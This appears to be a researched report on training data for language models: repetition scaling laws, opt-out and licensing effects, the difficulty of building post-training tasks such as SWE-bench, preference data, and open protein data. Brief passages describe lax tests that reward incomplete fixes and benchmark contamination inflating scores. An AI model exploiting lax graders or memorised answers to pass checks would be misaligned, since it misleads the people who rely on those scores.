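At the team's own ratio of tokens to bytes, the filtered Common Pile comes to about 460 billion tokens. A developer can stretch that by repeating it, and Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much each further pass is worth. They summarised the result in a formula:

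D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have helped the model as much. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15 from the experiments, that sets how fast repeated text loses its value.

For a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, four passes make R equal to 3, and the formula gives 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 3.7 trillion. The model reads 4 trillion tokens, so it gets nearly the full benefit. With 16 passes, R is 15 and the formula gives 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−1)), or about 10.5 trillion, so about a third of the reading is wasted. The value never exceeds 16 trillion, however many passes follow.

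An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

The formula gives a ceiling of about 7.4 trillion tokens for the Common Pile, a fifth of what Qwen3 trained on. This figure is an extrapolation, and there are ways to raise the ceiling. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English text could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests of natural language alone, and much code is openly licensed. The supply of permitted text is also growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from after 2019.

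The formula assumes that extra passes over the same text can become worthless but never harmful, which work from 2025 and 2026 has corrected. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million parameters were trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, and after enough passes their loss began to rise. The models were overfitting, memorising details of the training text that do not help with anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, but they removed most of the affected runs before fitting their formula.

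Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token as fresh and then add a penalty to the predicted loss. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Larger models therefore overfit sooner, and so do models with less text. The change alters the advice. For 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the older formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new one recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one predicted unseen text better, with a perplexity (a measure of error) of 17.7 against 19.3.

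They also found that using ten times the usual amount of weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Weight decay discourages memorisation by pulling a model's parameters towards zero during training. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used strong weight decay and also trained the model on copies of the text with random words hidden. The added benefit was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but the method required more computation.

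All of these experiments used corpora far smaller than the Common Pile, and larger corpora may tolerate more repetition. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) combines a mathematical analysis with tests on language models, and concludes that how many times a corpus can be repeated before the repeats are worth less than fresh text depends on its size and make-up. The penalty of Lovelace and colleagues also suggests that size matters. For a 7-billion-parameter model on 460 billion tokens, N/U is about 0.015, compared with 4.4 in the example above, so a model like Comma would overfit little. A trillion-parameter model on the same tokens would have a ratio of about 2 and might overfit a lot.

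The quality of text can also matter more than the quantity. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Fang and colleagues, who found that training repeatedly on filtered text could beat training on the original collection, which was ten times larger. However, a developer restricted to open licences has less text to choose from.

### Removing the sites that opted out

The opt-out rule leaves much more text to train on. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) defines the performance lost under this rule as the data compliance gap. This is the difference in test scores between a model trained on a whole corpus and an otherwise identical model trained on the same corpus without the opted-out sites.

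To measure it, they took FineWeb-Edu and removed every site that blocked any AI crawler on a list in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling when Common Crawl saved its pages. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version. Across ten general tests, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5, and the one trained on the filtered corpus averaged 42.8.

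The compliant model's small lead comes from one test, WinoGrande, on which it scored 57.5 against 52.2 for the model trained on the full corpus. On the other nine tests, the full-corpus model leads by 0.3 points. Chance could easily produce differences of this size in either direction, so the gap on general tests was probably close to zero.

The amount of text lost is not an obstacle. By the repetition formula, a developer could replace the missing 8% by training a second time on about one in eleven of the remaining documents. If opt-outs do harm, it will be because the missing pages contain something the rest of the corpus lacks.

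Losing news seemed likely to hurt performance, so Fan and colleagues also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens. The average score was 42.6, and scores did not fall even on questions about political claims and facts that change over time. The compliant models did somewhat worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to fool a model.

The loss was clearest in medicine. In a second experiment, the team took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without text from nine blocked medical sites such as WebMD and the *JAMA* journals. Including the medical text raised the score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a separate set of health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. In a much shorter version of the experiment, PubMedQA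 scores did not improve.

Adding the blocked news sites back brought no comparable benefit. But the news sites held only about 1 billion tokens and the medical sites about 10 billion, so the experiment doesn't show that a page of news is less useful than a page of medicine.

### Republished copies and small models

One reason for the small gap is that opting out removes a website's own pages but often leaves copies of its articles on other sites. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word-pieces with a *New York Times* page. Such documents made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the compliant one, a fall of only a quarter. Some of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had copied or quoted. Blocked sites can also contain text that is available elsewhere. For example, Medical Xpress, which blocks crawlers, republishes university press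 releases that are available from other sites.

Because of these copies, the near-zero gap measures only the effect of obeying each site's instructions. The gap could be larger if developers did without the publishers' writing altogether. A newspaper that blocks crawlers probably doesn't want a developer to train on its article through somebody's blog either.

The models' size is a further reason for caution, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters can't store many specific facts, and withholding some of them may make no visible difference. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-choice questions about *New York Times* articles. The model trained on the full corpus answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant one 27.5%, both barely above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o answered 89.8% correctly without being given the articles. A model that can learn this much from news could lose more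 if news were removed from its training data.

Apertus, the 70-billion-parameter Swiss model, was trained at a much larger scale on data that excluded opted-out content, but there is no equivalent model trained on the full web to compare it with. Site owners have also added more opt-outs in recent years, so a gap measured on the web as it was in January 2025 may not hold for later crawls.

### What books and newspapers add

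Evidence from a collection of pirated books supports the concern about small models. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested commercial models on 12,916 books, 6,349 of which were in Books3, a part of the Pile made up of roughly 195,000 books from a pirate library. They showed each model a short passage with a character's name removed and asked for the name. Because the books in Books3 might be more famous, they used the year of publication, which strongly predicted whether a book was included, to separate the effect of inclusion from that of fame.

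A book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 21 to 23% for OpenAI's GPT models and by 7 to 9% for Claude, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The effect was larger for less popular books, probably because the web has fewer reviews and summaries of them where a model could learn the same names. The companies' use of Books3 is inferred from these patterns, except in Llama's case.

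The legal scholar Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects to calling this a gain in performance. Earlier researchers had used the same missing-name test to detect memorisation, and a model that remembers a minor character's name isn't necessarily better at summarising, translating or reasoning. Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that the test is narrow. Their results are good evidence that large models retain particular books, but they provide little evidence of how much worse the models would be without them.

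The Norwegian experiments come closer to answering that. Norway's culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, and the National Library had digital copies of almost every book in Norwegian. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without protected books and newspapers and tested them on 28 Norwegian tasks. The base corpus included ordinary web text, so not all of it was openly licensed.

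| Text added to the base corpus | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| All protected books and newspapers | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books only | +3.22% |
| Fiction books only | −1.40% |

The first row compares two models trained from scratch for the same number of steps. The larger corpus also contained more foreign-language text, because the team kept the proportions of the languages fixed, so the protected works may not account for all of the improvement. For the other rows, the team trained the base model for 10,000 extra steps on the added text. It did not train a comparison model for 10,000 extra steps on ordinary text, so some of the gain may come from longer training. The loss from fiction may partly reflect the choice of tasks, since few of them reward good storytelling. The model trained on more fiction did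 produce more varied text.

Training on newspapers improved Norwegian models but made no difference in the English experiments of Fan and colleagues. The two studies differ in many ways, but a plausible explanation is that when a newspaper is removed from an English corpus, more copies and other accounts of the same events remain than in a smaller language. The stronger effect of Books3 on obscure books fits this explanation. If this is right, a licence rule does the most harm in small languages and specialist subjects.

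The Norwegian advantage nearly vanished when the team continued training Mistral 7B, a model already trained mostly on English, in Norwegian. It also shrank after the models were trained to follow instructions. To explain the Mistral result, De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on a lot of text may gain little from more text of any kind, or that Mistral's original training data may have included similar protected works. They could not tell which was right because Mistral's developer had not disclosed that data.

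## Is there open data for teaching models to carry out tasks?

Open task data exists for software, where the larger collections hold tens of thousands of tasks, and there are open sets of human judgements about model answers. For most other kinds of work, developers have to buy training tasks or build their own. Licences and opt-outs limit how much existing text a developer may use, but much of the data needed for post-training has never existed in a form that a model could practise on.

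The shortage matters more now that laboratories have moved most of their computing out of pretraining. Nathan Lambert, who runs the post-training nonprofit Trillium Labs, cited an estimate of this shift by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's fell from 67% to 7%.

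### The parts of a training task

Office work illustrates Hall's contrast between stored documents and unstored tasks. An accountant who closes a company's books for March leaves behind a set of accounts. By April the half-finished ledgers and the client's changes of mind are gone, so a model can read the finished accounts but cannot attempt the job. To make the job repeatable, someone has to preserve or rebuild the four parts of a task, which Hall calls the world, the intent, the tools and the grader.

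Software is the main exception, because programmers routinely save old versions of their code, the reasons for changing it and the tests that check it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on (2*x)/(x-1), and a programmer later fixed the bug and added a test.

| Part of the task | In the SymPy example |
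|---|---|
| World | SymPy's code just before the fix, with the right versions of Python and other software |
| Intent | The user's bug report |
| Tools | A command line and a way to edit files |
| Grader | The new test, which fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, plus older tests that must still pass |

In reinforcement learning, each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the environment. In a coding task, the model reads a bug report, then edits code and runs programs until it stops. A grader then runs tests that the model cannot see and gives a reward only if they all pass. The training algorithm makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. A Microsoft AI chart in Lambert's talk gives a median of 93 minutes and 249 turns per attempt for software engineering tasks, compared with 7 minutes and a single turn for maths and science.

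Hall's distinction between documents and tasks is weaker for mathematics. A textbook exercise needs no world or tools, and a program can grade it by comparing the model's final answer with the printed one. Ordinary documents can supply many tasks like this, but few in which the model has to act on something that responds to its actions.

### From 93,139 code changes to 500 tasks

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned bug reports into tasks on a large scale. They started from pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

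| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests from 12 Python projects | 93,139 | – |
| Accepted changes that resolve a reported issue and alter a test file | 11,407 | 12% |
| Tasks that install and run, with at least one test that the fix turns from fail to pass | 2,294 | 20% |

In Hall's terms, the first step removed changes with no clear intent or grader, and the second removed those whose world nobody could rebuild or whose grader did not work. Of the tasks that remained, 850 came from Django, a framework for building websites. Only 11 came from the 2,434 pull requests of Flask, a smaller framework.

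Many of the surviving tasks were unfair. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of them, with three developers per task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% for vague bug reports and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct fix. In one task, a user asked why the scikit-learn library ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the programmers later agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

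OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample. It dropped a task if even one reviewer found a serious fault, a rule it acknowledged was probably too strict. If the same share of all 2,294 tasks failed, about 730 would remain, fewer than one for every hundred pull requests.

OpenAI published 500 of the approved tasks as SWE-bench Verified, and later found faults in those too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500. Epoch AI separately put the invalid share at 5% to 10%, depending partly on how much a solver should know about each project's conventions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the solutions.

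One faulty task came from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The test calls a new function by name, but the bug report doesn't mention that name, which makes many correct fixes fail. Jimenez and colleagues had built an automatic filter to remove tasks with this fault, but it missed this one.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Programmers had written the bug reports and tests for each other, often during long discussions, and many of the tests check for one particular fix.

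These audits examined benchmarks that measure ability, but similar faults would also harm training. An overly strict test wastes an attempt by giving a correct fix no reward. An overly lax test is worse, because it rewards an incomplete fix and the model learns from it. For 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, lax tests were the fault that reviewers chose most often.

SWE-bench kept 2.5% of its raw material, not much less than the 3.6% of tokens that FineWeb-Edu kept. But that left FineWeb-Edu with 1.3 trillion tokens, and a small model could do the sorting. For SWE-bench, people had to set up a working environment by hand for each release of each project, and OpenAI's review needed three developers per task. Hall therefore considers the work closer to manufacturing than to curation.

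AI may make this data cheaper to produce. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while the engineers identified 249.

### Open tasks and private ones

Jimenez and colleagues also released 19,000 bug reports with their fixes, from 37 other projects. They found so many because they did not require tests, so a model can learn to imitate the fixes but there are no tests to grade its own attempts. An open model they trained on this data resolved 0.7% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 0.17% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 1.97% for Claude 2. By early 2026, the best models solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified.

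*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) released 4,723 validated tasks for reinforcement learning, along with the software for making more, and invited outsiders to add to them. Two other open collections from 2025 are larger. SWE-rebench has more than 21,000 tasks, and SWE-smith has about 50,000. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists many other descendants of SWE-bench, covering Java, visual bug reports and building new features, but most of these are meant for testing models rather than training them.

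Developers have also begun to share infrastructure for tasks outside coding. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) describes the OpenEnv Hub, a public collection of environments for AI agents that Meta and Hugging Face launched in October 2025. A hub makes environments easier to find and reuse, but somebody still has to build them. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert counts open environments for reinforcement learning among the research questions the field has badly neglected.

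Companies that hire experts to build tasks have little reason to give the tasks away. Mercor (2026), one of these companies, has published 480 benchmark tasks with all their files. It used another 1,928 tasks in consulting, investment banking and corporate law for training, and those are part of the off-the-shelf datasets it sells. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises similar products, including coding tasks that work with SWE-bench's software.

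Instruction data is easier to share because an example needs only a request and a good answer to imitate. SILO's *Data for training and evaluating agents* describes OpenThoughts as an open dataset for training reasoning models this way. According to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), the project began because open developers lacked reasoning data comparable to DeepSeek's. Larger versions of the dataset produced better results.

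Snowball, which the Marin project released in October 2026, is the best evidence of how far open post-training data can take a model. Its developers published the code and data for every stage, including post-training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Snowball level with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

Feuer writes that very little high-quality reinforcement learning data is public, and that other new laboratories have bought closed datasets instead. But a good part of the delay may also come from having less compute. When the team adjusted for training compute, Snowball ranked first among its peers, though its lead over the next model was not statistically significant, and Feuer considers this kind of comparison immature.

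### Human preferences

No program can check whether a story is engaging or a piece of advice is kind. For requests like these, developers collect preference data, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They use the choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual formula, which Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, dates from 1952:

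P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A leads by one point, it predicts 73%, and if A leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly.

A little of this data already exists on the web. Stanford Human Preferences, described in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), contains 385,000 preferences inferred from Reddit votes. A comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has more votes despite having had less time to collect them. But people wrote all the comments, so the votes don't reflect judgements of the mistakes that models make.

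Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, states that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In the course slides, Lambert instead writes "very few" and names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. The softer claim seems right, because Nvidia has published both the data and the instructions it gave to annotators.

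*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of the HelpSteer preference sets, with 40,476 comparisons under a CC BY licence. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, including specialists in science, programming and 13 languages. Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests how well such models pick the better answer. This was about 10 points higher than earlier reward models. Lambert warns that a reward model's accuracy is only a proxy for the quality of the language model it helps to train.

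Such data is scarce partly because it is expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 for roughly six weeks of deliveries, and buyers often throw out much of the early work. Vendors' default terms also often forbid publication, and laboratories normally keep their instructions to annotators private.

Preference data also loses value when another laboratory reuses it. Developers get the best results from comparisons between answers from their own current model, because each family of models has its own tendencies and errors. A laboratory can copy another's preference data for free but may gain much less from it than the original buyer did, so the economic case for sharing it is weaker than for sharing a pretraining corpus.

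Even a large open dataset can omit answers that some people want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English answers of 21 models suited the values of only 41% of respondents. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from a model in the ordinary way included one that reflected traditional values, so annotators who wanted such an answer usually could not choose one.

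Asking a model to write four answers that reflect different values raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

### Learning from a stronger model

Developers can replace many annotators with a strong language model, which writes example answers or judges pairs of answers at a fraction of the cost. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of comparisons, and that people and models agreed about as often, in one case 90% of the time. Models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but this may be because they share the same biases, in which case a second model will miss errors that a second person would catch.

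Two open preference datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 to judge responses. Wang and colleagues point out that the data can therefore be no more accurate than GPT-4, which scored 86% on a test where reward models trained on good human data did much better. GPT-4 also tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it.

OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of a dataset that contains ChatGPT's answers, even if anyone can download it. To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues generated answers with 17 models that permit commercial use, and replaced ChatGPT's side of the conversations with text from those models. They still needed a contract with Mistral for two of the models. A developer who does this can train only on the output of models whose owners allow it, and those may not be the strongest available.

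*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that using a model as the judge also shifts decisions about what counts as a good answer from annotators to the model and whoever writes its prompt. Human annotation has a related weakness, since many judgements come from very small groups, sometimes the developer's own staff.

Synthetic data is more reliable when a program can check it. In an example from Lambert's course, a model describes the ocean twice, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without. A few lines of code confirm which answer follows the instruction, so the label doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The same approach works for maths problems with known answers. Developers can therefore generate plenty of data where they already have a grader, but doing so does little to provide graders for the kinds of work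 that lack them.

### Records of real use

Conversations with deployed models show what people ask for, and some are public. WildChat contains a million conversations collected up to April 2024, and ShareGPT contains about 90,000 that users volunteered before April 2023. Both have open licences. Wang and colleagues took the prompts for HelpSteer3 from them, after removing material that included personal information. But old logs go out of date. Wang and colleagues suspect people gave ChatGPT easier requests in 2023 because they expected less of it.

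Companies with many users can keep collecting preference data from them. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and Midjourney trains its image generator on the pictures that users select. These choices are about the company's own current models, so they do not lose value as second-hand preference data does. Arena, a website where visitors compare models, sells such tests to companies and reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within eight months of starting to do so.

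A chat log records only part of a task. If someone asked for help with a spreadsheet, the log contains the request and perhaps a complaint about the result, but often not the spreadsheet. A developer then has the request but lacks the environment needed to carry it out and a way to grade the result. A company whose agent works directly in its customers' files could record much more of the task, but it could hardly publish such private material.

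## Does shared data help researchers make progress together?

A shared corpus saves each laboratory from having to build its own. Shared data can also help researchers who have never met build on one another's work, because they are working on the same problem and can compare results. The clearest success is in protein science, where an open archive and a regular blind contest helped make possible AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Studies of genes and gold deposits also link freer data to more discoveries. But visible data can draw researchers away from better problems, and a public test is a less reliable measure of models once they have trained on its answers.

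### The common-task method

In the common-task method, a field agrees on a dataset, a task and a way to score the results. Each team develops a program using the same examples, then runs it on a separate set of test examples. When one program scores higher, other teams can read how it works, copy the part that helped and try to improve on it. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) reports that government funders brought the practice to machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a slump in funding and interest, to better measure what their grants had achieved.

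Researchers can work with shared data without anyone managing them. Well-funded institutions can pay to collect and label the data so that newcomers don't have to, and researchers can judge a new idea by its score on that data faster than through peer review.

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is probably the best-known case. Researchers built it to test whether programs could recognise and locate objects. In 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Because everyone had used the same photographs, rivals could see that the method explained the win, and most of them soon switched to neural networks.

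### An archive of protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape can take months or years of laboratory work. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost at around $100,000 or more per structure.

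Biologists collect these measurements in the Protein Data Bank, which anyone can download for free. It opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to *Protein Data Bank*, a review of its holdings, and now has around 250,000. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, a paper on the archive's European branch, estimates that reproducing the archive's contents would cost about $19 billion, or roughly $100,000 for each structure it held at the time. That total includes repeated measurements of the same protein, some of which add little. Hill and Stein count about 130,000 unique structures and note that teams occasionally deposit hundreds of nearly identical ones on the same day.

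Running the archive costs far less than doing the experiments that fill it. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* lists the archive's budget as about $5 million a year. Research grants had already paid for the experiments, so the archive only needed scientists to deposit their results. Since the 1990s, they have had to deposit a structure to publish a paper about it, which largely solves the free-rider problem. A laboratory can still keep a deposited structure confidential until its paper appears, for up to a year.

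The Cambridge Structural Database, which holds 1.4 million crystal structures, no longer has public funding and charges subscribers. *Crystallography in Open Science and its open educational resources* reports that people can download individual structures for free but cannot download the whole collection, which someone training a model would want.

### CASP and AlphaFold

A program that predicts protein structures may do well only on proteins its builders have already seen, so an archive of known structures can't show by itself whether the method works. In 1994 computational biologists started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blind contest held every two years. Laboratories that have measured a protein's structure but not yet released it give the organisers the protein's amino acid sequence. Teams predict the structure, and independent assessors compare the predictions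 with the measurements.

The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids a team placed close to their measured positions. Assessors have long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. Hill and Stein report that through 2016, the winning team's average rarely passed 40. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

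Even CASP's years of slow progress were useful. In The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, its founder, John Moult, recalls "enthusiasms" that researchers would have pursued for years if the contest had not shown that they didn't work. The contest also costs little. Its organisers' 2024 grant from the US National Institutes of Health was about the price of six protein structures, at $638,990 according to the grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

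DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on the structures in the Protein Data Bank and on public databases of protein sequences. By comparing related proteins from many species, the model can find pairs of positions that tend to change together, which suggests that they are close to each other in the folded protein. DeepMind also trained it on some of the model's own confident predictions.

*PDBe and PDBe‐KB* states that AlphaFold would have been impossible without the archive. This can't be tested directly, but the results for RNA, another chain molecule that folds, support the claim. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report that the best predictions for most single proteins in the 2024 contest were about as accurate as experimental error allows. Predictions for RNA were poor unless a similar structure was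 already known, and deep learning did no better than older methods. The researchers think the most likely reason is that the archive holds far fewer RNA structures, although RNA may also be harder to predict.

### What happens when data becomes free

There is no control group for AlphaFold, but economists have studied cases where some data was free and similar data was not. Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project and a company called Celera were both sequencing human genes. If Celera sequenced a gene first, it could restrict use of the data for up to two years, until the public project sequenced the gene again. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) estimates that these restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%, compared with what would have happened if the genes had always been in the public domain. The effect persisted after the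 restrictions ended.

The genes Celera sequenced first may have been less promising anyway, in which case the estimate overstates the effect. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from Celera sequencing some genes earlier than the public project would have. Williams therefore provides good evidence that restrictions slowed the use of existing data, but not that the world would have been better off without Celera.

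*The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) compares gold exploration before and after NASA's Landsat satellites mapped each region. Clouds and technical failures delayed usable images of some regions, which served as a comparison group. Mapping nearly doubled the rate of significant gold discoveries, and newcomers' share of those discoveries rose from about 10% to 25%. That works out to about five times as many discoveries by newcomers and about two-thirds more by established firms. However, cloudy regions may differ from clear ones in other ways, such as how easy they are to explore.

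Landsat's images were new as well as public, so the gold study can't separate the value of having the data from the value of making it open. Researchers might have made some of the same discoveries if a company had sold the images. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan) comes closer to isolating the effect of openness, because it examines what happened when Landsat data became easier for scientists to obtain. The quantity and quality of research rose substantially, and scientists with fewer resources benefited disproportionately. This fits the economic argument that fees mainly exclude small users.

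### AlphaFold's free database

In July 2021 DeepMind released 365,000 predicted protein structures for free, and a year later it expanded the collection to more than 200 million. Hill and Stein used the release as a natural experiment. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures biologists had already measured, but 92% of the 570,000 well-documented proteins in the sample had no measured structure. Basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on the others.

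For example, the biochemist Andrea Pauli's team knew that zebrafish fertilisation requires a protein on the egg called Bouncer, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known sperm protein helped the team work out that three sperm proteins might join together to bind Bouncer, and experiments supported the idea.

Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research, although their data covered only three years and missed much of the work that companies keep private. The gain in basic research is also relative, so total research may have grown by much less if scientists simply moved from well-studied proteins to neglected ones. Since everyone got the predictions for free, there is no way to tell how much a paid database would have achieved.

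*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) looked instead at which structures laboratories went on to measure. It compared proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently with those it predicts less well, before and after the release. For proteins whose full structure it predicts confidently, the rate of new deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures with novel shapes became less common.

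Hill and Stein, by contrast, found almost no change in the overall number of new structures. Both results could be right if laboratories shifted their effort towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts well. Those proteins also tend to have better-studied relatives, so they might have attracted more experiments even without AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans adjusted for this by letting proteins with different histories follow different trends, but the adjustment covers only the differences they could measure. If Mohnen and Gans are right, the archive is gaining detail on familiar proteins faster than new kinds of protein, and future models will learn from that uneven record.

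### How visible data can narrow a search

A published result can discourage people from looking for a better one. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) names this after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there. In the paper's model, five people each choose one of five projects whose values are hidden, see what everyone found, and choose again. In one version, each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. People who choose the same project each receive its full value.

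With no information, the five people try different projects, and each expects to earn 3.6 in the first round. There is a 67% chance that someone finds a project worth 15. In the second round, everyone chooses the best project found, which is worth 11.0 on average, so each person expects 14.6 in total.

Suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice guarantees 12, while a person who explored alone would expect a total of 11.4 (3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second). So everyone chooses the project worth 6, nobody finds one worth 15, and each person ends up 2.6 worse off on average than with no information.

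The information was accurate, and the group could have used it to average 15.4 by having four people explore the other projects while the fifth took the 6. The loss comes from free riding, because each person would rather let someone else explore.

Hoelzemann and colleagues had 180 people play a similar game for money. Revealing a middling project cut the chance of finding the best one by 56% and group earnings by about 5%, compared with revealing nothing. Revealing the best project raised earnings. When only one person could profit from each project, the harm from revealing a middling one disappeared.

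Medical research shows a similar pattern. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder. Researchers concentrated on that gene and did not identify the true cause, a different gene, until 1999. Across thousands of diseases, those with a moderate genetic lead before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to see a later breakthrough than those with only weak leads. To test whether the moderate leads caused this difference, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists tend to start with genes humans share with mice, because they are cheaper to study. Scientists had published data on both groups of diseases, so the result is not evidence for keeping data secret.

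Machine learning researchers also tend to reuse the same familiar datasets. Koch and colleagues measured this from 2015 to 2020 using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of research. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if researchers use all the datasets for a task equally and 1 if they use only one. The median across tasks reached 0.60 in 2020. For example, five datasets used 53, 24, 15, 6 and 2 times would have a coefficient of 0.60. Datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

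Some concentration on shared datasets is necessary, since researchers can't compare scores from different tests. A poor match between dataset and task is more worrying. Koch and colleagues found that only 7.5% of papers on generating images used datasets made for that purpose, while many used datasets made for other tasks, such as ImageNet. They did not measure whether this slowed progress, and their figures predate today's language models.

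### Contaminated benchmarks

Published tests are also vulnerable to contamination, which happens when the questions and answers end up in training data. A model can then recall answers it couldn't work out. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a test and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. Its score will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, which is 10 points too high. A model that can solve 90% of the questions would gain only 2 points from the same memorisation, so contamination makes weak models look closer to strong ones.

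Measuring the effect in a real model is harder, because finding a leaked question does not show how much it helped the model. The earlier comparison of Soofi S with Nvidia's model of the same design gives only a hint. Soofi S matched it in English but fell behind on the programming test built to avoid leaks. That gap could be due to contamination or to weaker training in programming.

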